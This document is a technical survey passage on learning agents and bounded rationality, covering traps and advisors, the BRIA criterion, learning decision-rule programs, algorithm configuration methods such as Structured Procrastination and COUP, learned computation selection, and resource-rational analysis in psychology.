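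Kosoy's pair of environments is not learnable, because no policy can bring its regret below about 1/2 in both. If there is no trap, a million wasted rounds add at most 1 − γ^1,000,000 to regret. This is about 0.001 if γ is one billionth below 1, and it goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. An agent can therefore still meet the standard after a slow start, but no longer after a permanent loss.

Researchers usually make classes learnable by assuming there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and returning the agent to the start after each one. Kosoy considers neither approach acceptable for controlling a spaceship or performing surgery, unless a simulation can reliably replace practice. She concludes that an agent needs prior knowledge to avoid traps, and proposes supplying it through an advisor, such as a person, who takes an action whenever the agent asks.

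The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. In Kosoy's pair of environments, the agent can ask once, see which action the advisor takes, and repeat it forever. In general, the agent acts on its own only when it has enough evidence that the action is safe. Kosoy's bound on regret shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4). If 1 − γ is 10,000 times smaller, the bound is ten times smaller, but the agent asks for advice about ten times as often. The result covers only a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must set the algorithm for a particular γ in advance.

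Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, Mentee, for all computable environments. It leaves all exploration to a mentor. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to 0. They do not assume that the mentor ever acts optimally, so they do not guarantee that Mentee will.

Under both proposals, the agent relies on someone else's knowledge instead of running dangerous tests. It is no longer expected to learn in every environment, but it need not be required to press the red button.

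### A single decision with high stakes

Some decisions matter greatly even when they do not affect later options. Rewards in the BRIA theory lie between 0 and 1, so one round can change the average reward over *T* rounds by at most 1/*T*, which goes to 0 as *T* grows, however important the decision is to the agent.

The same can be true of infinitely many important decisions. Suppose they come in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that 20 of them fall in the first million rounds. Consider a program that always takes the worst option in these rounds and estimates a reward of 1, but runs the auction in all other rounds. It never rejects a hypothesis in an important round, because no hypothesis can promise more than 1, and the auction provides the necessary tests in the other rounds. Over the first million rounds, the important ones add at most 20 to its overestimation, or 0.00002 per round. The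 program is therefore a BRIA, although it gets every important decision wrong.

Lattimore and Hutter mention that weak asymptotic optimality could be remedied by requiring the number of serious mistakes to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of rounds. This would exclude the program just described, whose number of mistakes grows exactly as fast as a logarithm. They do not adopt this requirement because even their weaker version is too demanding for some discount weights.

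We can infer something about a single decision from success over a sequence if nothing distinguishes that decision from the others. Suppose an agent chooses badly in 1% of 10,000 rounds. If we pick one of the 10,000 rounds at random, the chance that the agent chose badly in it is 1%. But if we know that the round is important, and important rounds are rare, we can infer little about it from the 1% figure.

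The choice of sequence can also change which option looks better. Suppose an operation cures 70% of patients under 80 but only 40% of those 80 or older, while a drug cures 60% of both groups. If one patient in 20 is 80 or older, always operating cures 68.5% of all patients, so the operation looks better than the drug, even though the drug is better for a patient of 85.

Reichenbach met this problem when he tried to explain what a probability could mean for a single event. His advice was to use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. The BRIA theory offers a partial substitute if the rewards are 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. Efficiently computable hypotheses can make different recommendations and promises for different ages, so a BRIA must eventually cure at least

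0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 69.5%

of patients on average. It can do this only by giving the drug to nearly all of the older ones. Nobody has to decide beforehand that age matters, as long as older patients continue to make up a steady share of the cases. If they become ever rarer, the criterion no longer constrains how the agent treats them.

The long-run standard doesn't apply to a decision that belongs to no recurring, recognizable kind. This makes the standard incomplete but doesn't refute it, since the standard doesn't require a bad choice. Bounded optimality does apply to such a decision, but it relies on probabilities that can't be checked against a record of similar decisions.

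### Rewards in later rounds

A BRIA considers only the current round, so it can do poorly even without traps or rare decisions. Suppose that in each round an agent can either spend, which pays 0.4, or invest, which pays 0.2. Either option pays an extra 0.6 if the agent invested in the previous round. An agent that always invests earns 0.8 per round, and one that always spends earns 0.4. But in any single round, spending pays 0.2 more than investing.

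A BRIA has to learn to spend. Consider a hypothesis that always recommends spending and promises exactly the resulting reward, either 0.4 or 1. Because its promises are always accurate, the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high. If the agent invests in a share *q* of the rounds, the promises average 0.4 + 0.6*q*, but the agent's rewards average only 0.4 + 0.4*q*. To avoid overestimating, the agent must let *q* go to 0, so its average reward falls to 0.4, half of what it could get.

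Here, as with the red button, the criterion requires the worse policy. It is therefore wrong as a general standard for agents that care about their total reward. Oesterheld and colleagues do not offer it as one, and the restriction does no harm for bets that affect nothing after the round. Asymptotic optimality does take later rewards into account, but to meet it an agent must explore whole courses of action, which is why traps are so dangerous for it.

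The designer can sometimes remove the difficulty by making each decision cover more time. Suppose the agent chooses a plan for ten rounds and receives the average reward over those rounds. Investing throughout gives at least 0.74, and spending throughout gives at most 0.46, so a BRIA that chooses between these two plans learns to invest. If it can choose any plan, it learns to invest nine times and spend in the last round, because spending then lowers the reward of the next plan instead of the current one. This averages 0.76 per round, close to the best possible 0.8. Longer plans reduce the remaining loss, but they leave the agent with fewer decisions to learn from and more plans to choose between, and there are already 1,024 plans for ten rounds.

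Oesterheld and colleagues also suggest in a footnote, without developing the idea, that a *combinatorial auction* could optimize choices across decisions. In such an auction, bidders make offers for bundles of goods instead of single ones. If hypotheses could bid for control of several decisions together, one that recommends investing now could recover its loss from the next round's reward.

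## Learning how much to compute

Bounded optimality requires the best program for a machine, which perhaps nobody can find, while long-run standards allow an agent to begin badly. One can combine the two by making the best program a target to approach through learning. Russell and Subramanian took a first step. They showed how to build the best program when the designer knows the quality of every decision rule, then worked out how much an agent loses if the designer has to learn the rules and their qualities from experience.

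### Learning the parts of a program

The agent again runs decision rules in a fixed order until it has to act. The designer collects training episodes and, for each possible running time, uses a learning algorithm to pick one rule from all those that run in that time. The algorithm only has to find a rule that is probably almost as good as the best of them, and it does not assume that any of them is correct. Computer scientists call this *agnostic learning*. The designer then estimates the quality of each learned rule and builds the sequence that is best according to these estimates.

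Suppose each learned rule is within ε of the best rule for its running time, except with probability δ, and each quality estimate is within ε_q of the truth, except with probability δ_q. Let *m* be the number of rules in the best program. Russell and Subramanian's Theorem 7 says that the designer's program *l* then satisfies

V(*l*_opt, *M*, **E**) − V(*l*, *M*, **E**) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

with probability greater than 1 − *m*(δ + δ_q). For ε = 0.02, ε_q = 0.01, *m* = 3 and δ = δ_q = 0.01, the program loses at most 0.04 with probability above 0.94.

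To illustrate the proof, suppose the best program has a value of 0.30. If we replace each of its rules with the learned rule that has the same running time, the value falls to no less than 0.28, because a program's value is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules. The designer's estimate for this second program is at least 0.27. If the designer prefers a third program, that program's estimate must be at least as high, so its true value is at least 0.26.

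The last step needs accurate estimates for whichever rules the designer picks, and these may not be in the best program. It therefore seems safer to add up the chances of a bad estimate over every candidate rule, not just *m* of them. With the mail sorter's 40 networks, the total chance of failure would then be 3 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.01 = 0.43 instead of 0.06. About 50% more test letters would bring the total back to 0.06. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, about 26,500 letters are enough for δ_q = 0.01, and about 39,400 are enough for the required δ_q = 0.00075.

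The theorem thus gives a learner a one-shot target and, unlike the BRIA criterion, specifies how close the learner will be to it after a finite amount of experience. This requires strong assumptions. The environment must be *stationary*, meaning that later episodes come from the same distribution as the training episodes, and the designer must already know how long each rule takes and how probable each deadline is. The learner is also outside the agent, so training mistakes and training time do not count against the program, whereas an agent that sorted real mail while learning would lose reward on every letter it misdirected.

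Russell and Subramanian consider stationarity too restrictive, partly because an agent's learning may change the episodes it meets later. They also warn that an agent that includes its own learner may never settle on a program if its program is too small for its environment. The agent would have to adapt to the near future and rewrite its program as it became obsolete. For example, the best program for a mail sorter with room for only one set of networks might be one that relearns how to read handwritten cards each December and typed bills each January.

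### Finding good settings for a solver

Computer scientists face a practical version of the designer's problem when they tune *solvers*, programs for hard computational problems. A SAT solver, for example, determines whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Solvers have many adjustable settings, and a complete choice of settings is called a *configuration*. No known configuration is fast on every formula, but a user usually cares only about formulas of a certain kind. *Algorithm configuration* is the search for a configuration that does well on problems drawn from the distribution the user faces.

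Here the running times are unknown, and measuring them takes time. They can also vary widely from problem to problem. Suppose a configuration needs 1 second for almost every problem but a million seconds for one problem in a million. Its average running time is about 2 seconds, but the average over a sample of 1,000 problems will almost certainly be 1 second.

Kleinberg, Leyton-Brown and Lucier (2017), in *Efficiency Through Procrastination*, therefore allow the search to disregard part of a small share δ of the slowest runs. They call a configuration *(ε, δ)-optimal* if there is a time limit that it exceeds on at most a share δ of problems, and if its average time, with longer runs cut off at that limit, is at most 1 + ε times the best average of any configuration. They illustrate this with three configurations and 1,000 equally likely problems:

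| Configuration | Running times | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms on every problem | 10 ms |
| 2 | 11 ms on 990 problems, 1,000 ms on 10 | 20.89 ms |
| 3 | 5 ms on 800 problems, 100 ms on 100, 1,000 ms on 100 | 114 ms |

Configuration 1 has the best average. With a limit of 11 ms, configuration 2 is 10% slower than configuration 1 and exceeds the limit on 1% of problems, so it is (0.1, 0.01)-optimal. Configuration 3 averages less than 10 ms if one cuts off the slowest fifth of its runs at 5 ms, so it is (0, 0.2)-optimal. A user who can give up on a fifth of the problems might well prefer configuration 3.

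Their search method, *Structured Procrastination*, postpones difficult runs. It starts every run with a very short time limit. If a configuration doesn't solve a problem within the limit, the method puts the problem at the back of that configuration's queue and doubles the limit for the next attempt. At each step it works on the configuration with the lowest average time so far, counting an unfinished run as if it had ended at its limit.

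In the example, once the limit reaches 8 ms, configuration 3 finishes 80% of its problems in 5 ms each and averages 5.6 ms. The other two have finished nothing and average 8 ms, so the method concentrates on configuration 3. But it eventually has to go back to the problems it postponed. Once those problems have run for 32 ms each, configuration 3 averages 10.4 ms, while configuration 1 turns out to need only 10 ms. If the search goes on long enough, it returns configuration 1.

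For *n* configurations, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the search finds an (ε, δ)-optimal configuration with high probability after a time of about

*n* · OPT / (δε²),

multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic factor, where OPT is the best average running time. They also prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than the logarithmic factor. A search has to try all *n* configurations, run each about 1/δ times to see a rare slow run, and see about 1/ε² slow runs to judge how common they are.

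Earlier methods have no such guarantee. They stop a run only at a fixed maximum time or at a limit based on a run that has already finished. Suppose one of 100 configurations takes a second on every problem and the others take a day. An earlier method has to finish its first run before it can set a shorter limit, so it has a 99% chance of losing a day, whereas Structured Procrastination would have switched to another configuration after a few seconds.

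A worst-case guarantee can still be loose. For the three configurations above, with ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the full formula allows about two and a half hours of computing. Running all three on all 1,000 problems takes 145 seconds. The method can't use this to stop sooner because it isn't given the total number of problems.

If there are too many configurations to try, the guarantee has to be weaker still, because the best one may be the last one tried. In that case, Kleinberg and colleagues sample configurations at random and compare the result with the best configuration left after excluding the fastest fraction γ. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including one of the fastest 1%. A bounded designer can meet this standard because it doesn't require finding the best configuration.

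### Faster searches and other measures of success

Later researchers made these searches faster. *LeapsAndBounds* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2018) starts with a guess at the best average time, gives each configuration a time budget based on that guess, and raises the guess if no configuration succeeds. It also stops testing a configuration early if its running times vary little. Weisz and colleagues compared it with Structured Procrastination on 972 configurations of the SAT solver minisat and 20,118 generated formulas, using running times recorded in advance. With ε and δ both set to 0.2, LeapsAndBounds needed 933.5 days of processor time and Structured Procrastination needed 1,850.5. If interrupted runs could be resumed, the figures were 368.5 and 1,169.4 days. Both methods chose the same configuration, which was the best of the 972 ignoring the slowest fifth of runs.

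*Procrastinating with Confidence* (2019) explains that the older method is slow because it treats every case like the worst case. The method runs every configuration enough times to estimate its running time accurately, even when that precision is unnecessary.

Average running time is also a poor measure of what many users want. Someone with a deadline may not care whether a late answer is an hour or a week late. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2023) therefore scores each run with a utility that falls from 1 to 0 as the running time grows. In the long run, its search method returns the best algorithm with high probability. It also has a finite guarantee, which specifies how much testing is enough to get within ε of the best. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration for Infinite Parameter Spaces* (2024) introduces COUP, a method that extends the approach to infinitely many configurations.

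Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, tested an improved COUP against SMAC, a widely used method that relies on rules of thumb and offers no guarantee. They ran both on four SAT solvers and 20 sets of problems, with four days of training for each combination. An answer had a utility of 1 if it took less than a millisecond and 0 if it took more than an hour, and in between each doubling of the time reduced the utility by about 0.046. In 71 of the 80 comparisons, the two methods found configurations whose utilities were within 10% of each other. In the other nine, SMAC did better in five and COUP in four. COUP also proved a limit on how far its choice might be from the best, although for some sets of problems this limit was still wide after four days.

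COUP also has to decide whether to test known configurations further or sample new ones. Suppose it can prove that its best configuration has an expected utility of at least 0.5, and that none of those sampled so far exceeds 0.6. More testing could raise the proven utility by at most 0.1, while a new configuration might add another 0.4. Graham and colleagues use this comparison and the chance that a new sample would beat all the earlier ones to decide when to look for new configurations.

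They describe algorithm configuration as a bandit problem where the aim is to identify the best arm rather than minimize regret. A bad configuration wastes the searcher's time but doesn't harm the user, who receives only the final choice. As in Theorem 7, the learning happens before scoring begins. This makes a finite guarantee easier to obtain, but such a search doesn't help an agent that must earn its reward while it learns.

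The choice of utility function can change the result, just as it can for bounded optimality. Graham and colleagues examined the 2023 SAT Competition, which gave solvers up to 5,000 seconds per formula. Under the competition's type of scoring, the winner remains best for limits above about 1,000 seconds, but the fourth-ranked solver is better for most shorter limits. But at every time limit, the winner had solved at least as many formulas as the solvers ranked 8th and 16th, so no utility function that favours faster answers would put either of those two first.

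### Learning the value of another computation

A configuration search produces a program with fixed settings. An agent can do better if its program decides how much to compute in each case, but calculating the value of a computation exactly may take longer than the computation itself. The method in *Learning to select computations* learns to approximate this value from simulated practice.

The method relies on two quantities that are easier to calculate. One is the expected benefit of a computation if the agent acts immediately afterwards, VOI₁. The other is the benefit of learning everything relevant to the decision, VPI. If more computation never makes decisions worse on average, the benefit of computing once and then continuing optimally lies between these two. A third quantity, VPI_sub, is the benefit of learning everything about the part of the problem that the computation concerns.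 The program estimates the value of a computation as

*w*₁ · VOI₁ + *w*₂ · VPI + *w*₃ · VPI_sub − *w*₄ · cost,

where the first three weights add up to 1, and *w*₄ is at least 1 to allow for the cost of later computations. It carries out the computation with the highest estimate and acts when no estimate is positive. To find good weights, the designer tries various combinations on simulated problems and keeps the one that earns the most.

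This can correct the mistake of looking only one computation ahead. In the earlier example, finding a digit of pi takes two steps, at a cost of 0.05 each. VOI₁ is 0 for the first step, but VPI is 0.2. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both 0.5 and *w*₄ is 1, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the agent takes the first step and then the second.

*Learning to select computations* compares the method with others on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, an agent can gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting one of two outcomes, but each piece reduces its reward. The learned program earned at most 5.2% less than the optimal policy. Where gathering more than one piece was optimal, the learned program earned on average 20.3% more than a program that looked one computation ahead.

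In the second problem, the agent chooses among two to five options and can first simulate any of them repeatedly, up to a limit. In the third, it plans a route through a branching tree. The reward at each point is either 1 or −1, and the agent can reveal any of these rewards in exchange for a penalty. The table gives the average reward minus the penalty for computing, with the planning results given per action. The "blinkered" approximation, which Hay and colleagues devised for choices among options, evaluates whole sequences of computations, but only about one option at a time.

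| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Looking one computation ahead | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Blinkered approximation | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The optimal policy for choosing an option earned 0.660, so the learned program reached 99.1% of the optimum. For planning, calculating the optimal policy was feasible only for small trees, where the learned program reached 98.4% of the optimum. A deep neural network, a general-purpose method that learns by trial and error, earned only 0.58 at choosing options, despite over five times as much training. This suggests that the learned program did well largely because its designers had given it the right quantities to weigh.

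Those comparisons leave out the time needed to select a computation, but that time counts in a simulated emergency. A manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and can use a supercomputer to simulate the damage to one city at a time. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that is badly hit costs 20. Each city starts with a 10% chance of serious damage, so staying has an expected cost of 2 and evacuation is better. One simulation without damage lowers the chance to 5%, at which both choices have an expected cost of 1. A second simulation without damage lowers the chance to 3.3% and the expected cost of staying to 0.67, which makes staying better. A manager who looks only one simulation ahead therefore has no reason to run the first, because it can't make staying better than evacuating.

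The learned program needed a few milliseconds to select a simulation. Even when each selection was counted as taking 3.6 seconds, the program lost time for at most one simulation over the 24 hours. The program made better evacuation decisions than a manager who divided the simulations equally among the cities, and its advantage was larger with 30 cities than with 10.

The results come from small artificial problems and again exclude training time. The method also needs an exact model of how each computation changes the agent's beliefs. It is most promising where the same kind of decision recurs often enough to justify the training, and where each computation takes far longer than choosing which one to run.

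### People as learners and as subjects

People are very selective about what they compute. *Learning to select computations* notes that the chess computer Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, while Kasparov examined about three a second. The paper cites psychological research suggesting that people acquire this selectivity through experience, by learning which mental operations tend to be useful in which situations. According to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), research by Paul Krueger and others on how people learn to plan inspired the machine method. If people learn this way, we should expect them to approach resource-rational planning with practice instead of planning that way from the start. But knowing how they learn does not tell us how close to the optimum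 they get, or how soon.

Psychologists who use resource-rational analysis begin with a model of an optimal mind and add limits when people's behaviour departs from it. In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) asks why they should not begin with a very limited mind and remove limits instead, and uses a theory of learning in the limit to defend starting with the optimal mind.

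His answer is that they can refute the more rational model if it is false, but not always the less rational one. Suppose we ask whether limited memory affects how people revise probabilities. If it does, a hard enough task will eventually reveal errors that a mind without this limit would not make. If it does not, people will keep succeeding, but a sceptic can always say that the next task will be hard enough to expose the limit.

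A psychologist who assumes there is no limit until such an error appears will therefore reach the truth and never abandon it, like Anna with her sequence of digits. If she instead assumes a limit from the start and never gives up that assumption, she will miss the truth if there is no limit. If she gives up the assumption after a long run of successes, she may, like Ben, be abandoning the correct answer.

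The argument depends on what "more rational" means. For Fleig-Goldstein, one agent is more rational than another if it lacks at least one of the other's limits and has no additional ones. He can therefore rank an agent limited only in memory above one limited in both memory and energy, but he can't compare an agent limited only in memory with one limited only in energy. Ranking agents by a score, such as the accuracy of their probabilities, would not support the argument, because an agent's score could stay near one value for any length of time and then move to another. No data would therefore refute a claim about the score's long-run value.

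Fleig-Goldstein also counts anything that impairs performance as a limit, even a poor use of available energy. Every agent is then optimal relative to its limits, so no evidence could refute the claim that people are resource-rational. He accepts this because psychologists can still test claims about which limits people have. But his argument therefore can't show whether people use their resources well in the ordinary sense.

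The argument justifies a way of choosing models, so it concerns the psychologist and not the people she studies. She has reason to start from the ideal model even if she expects it to fail. With this method, she learns about people's minds mainly from their mistakes.
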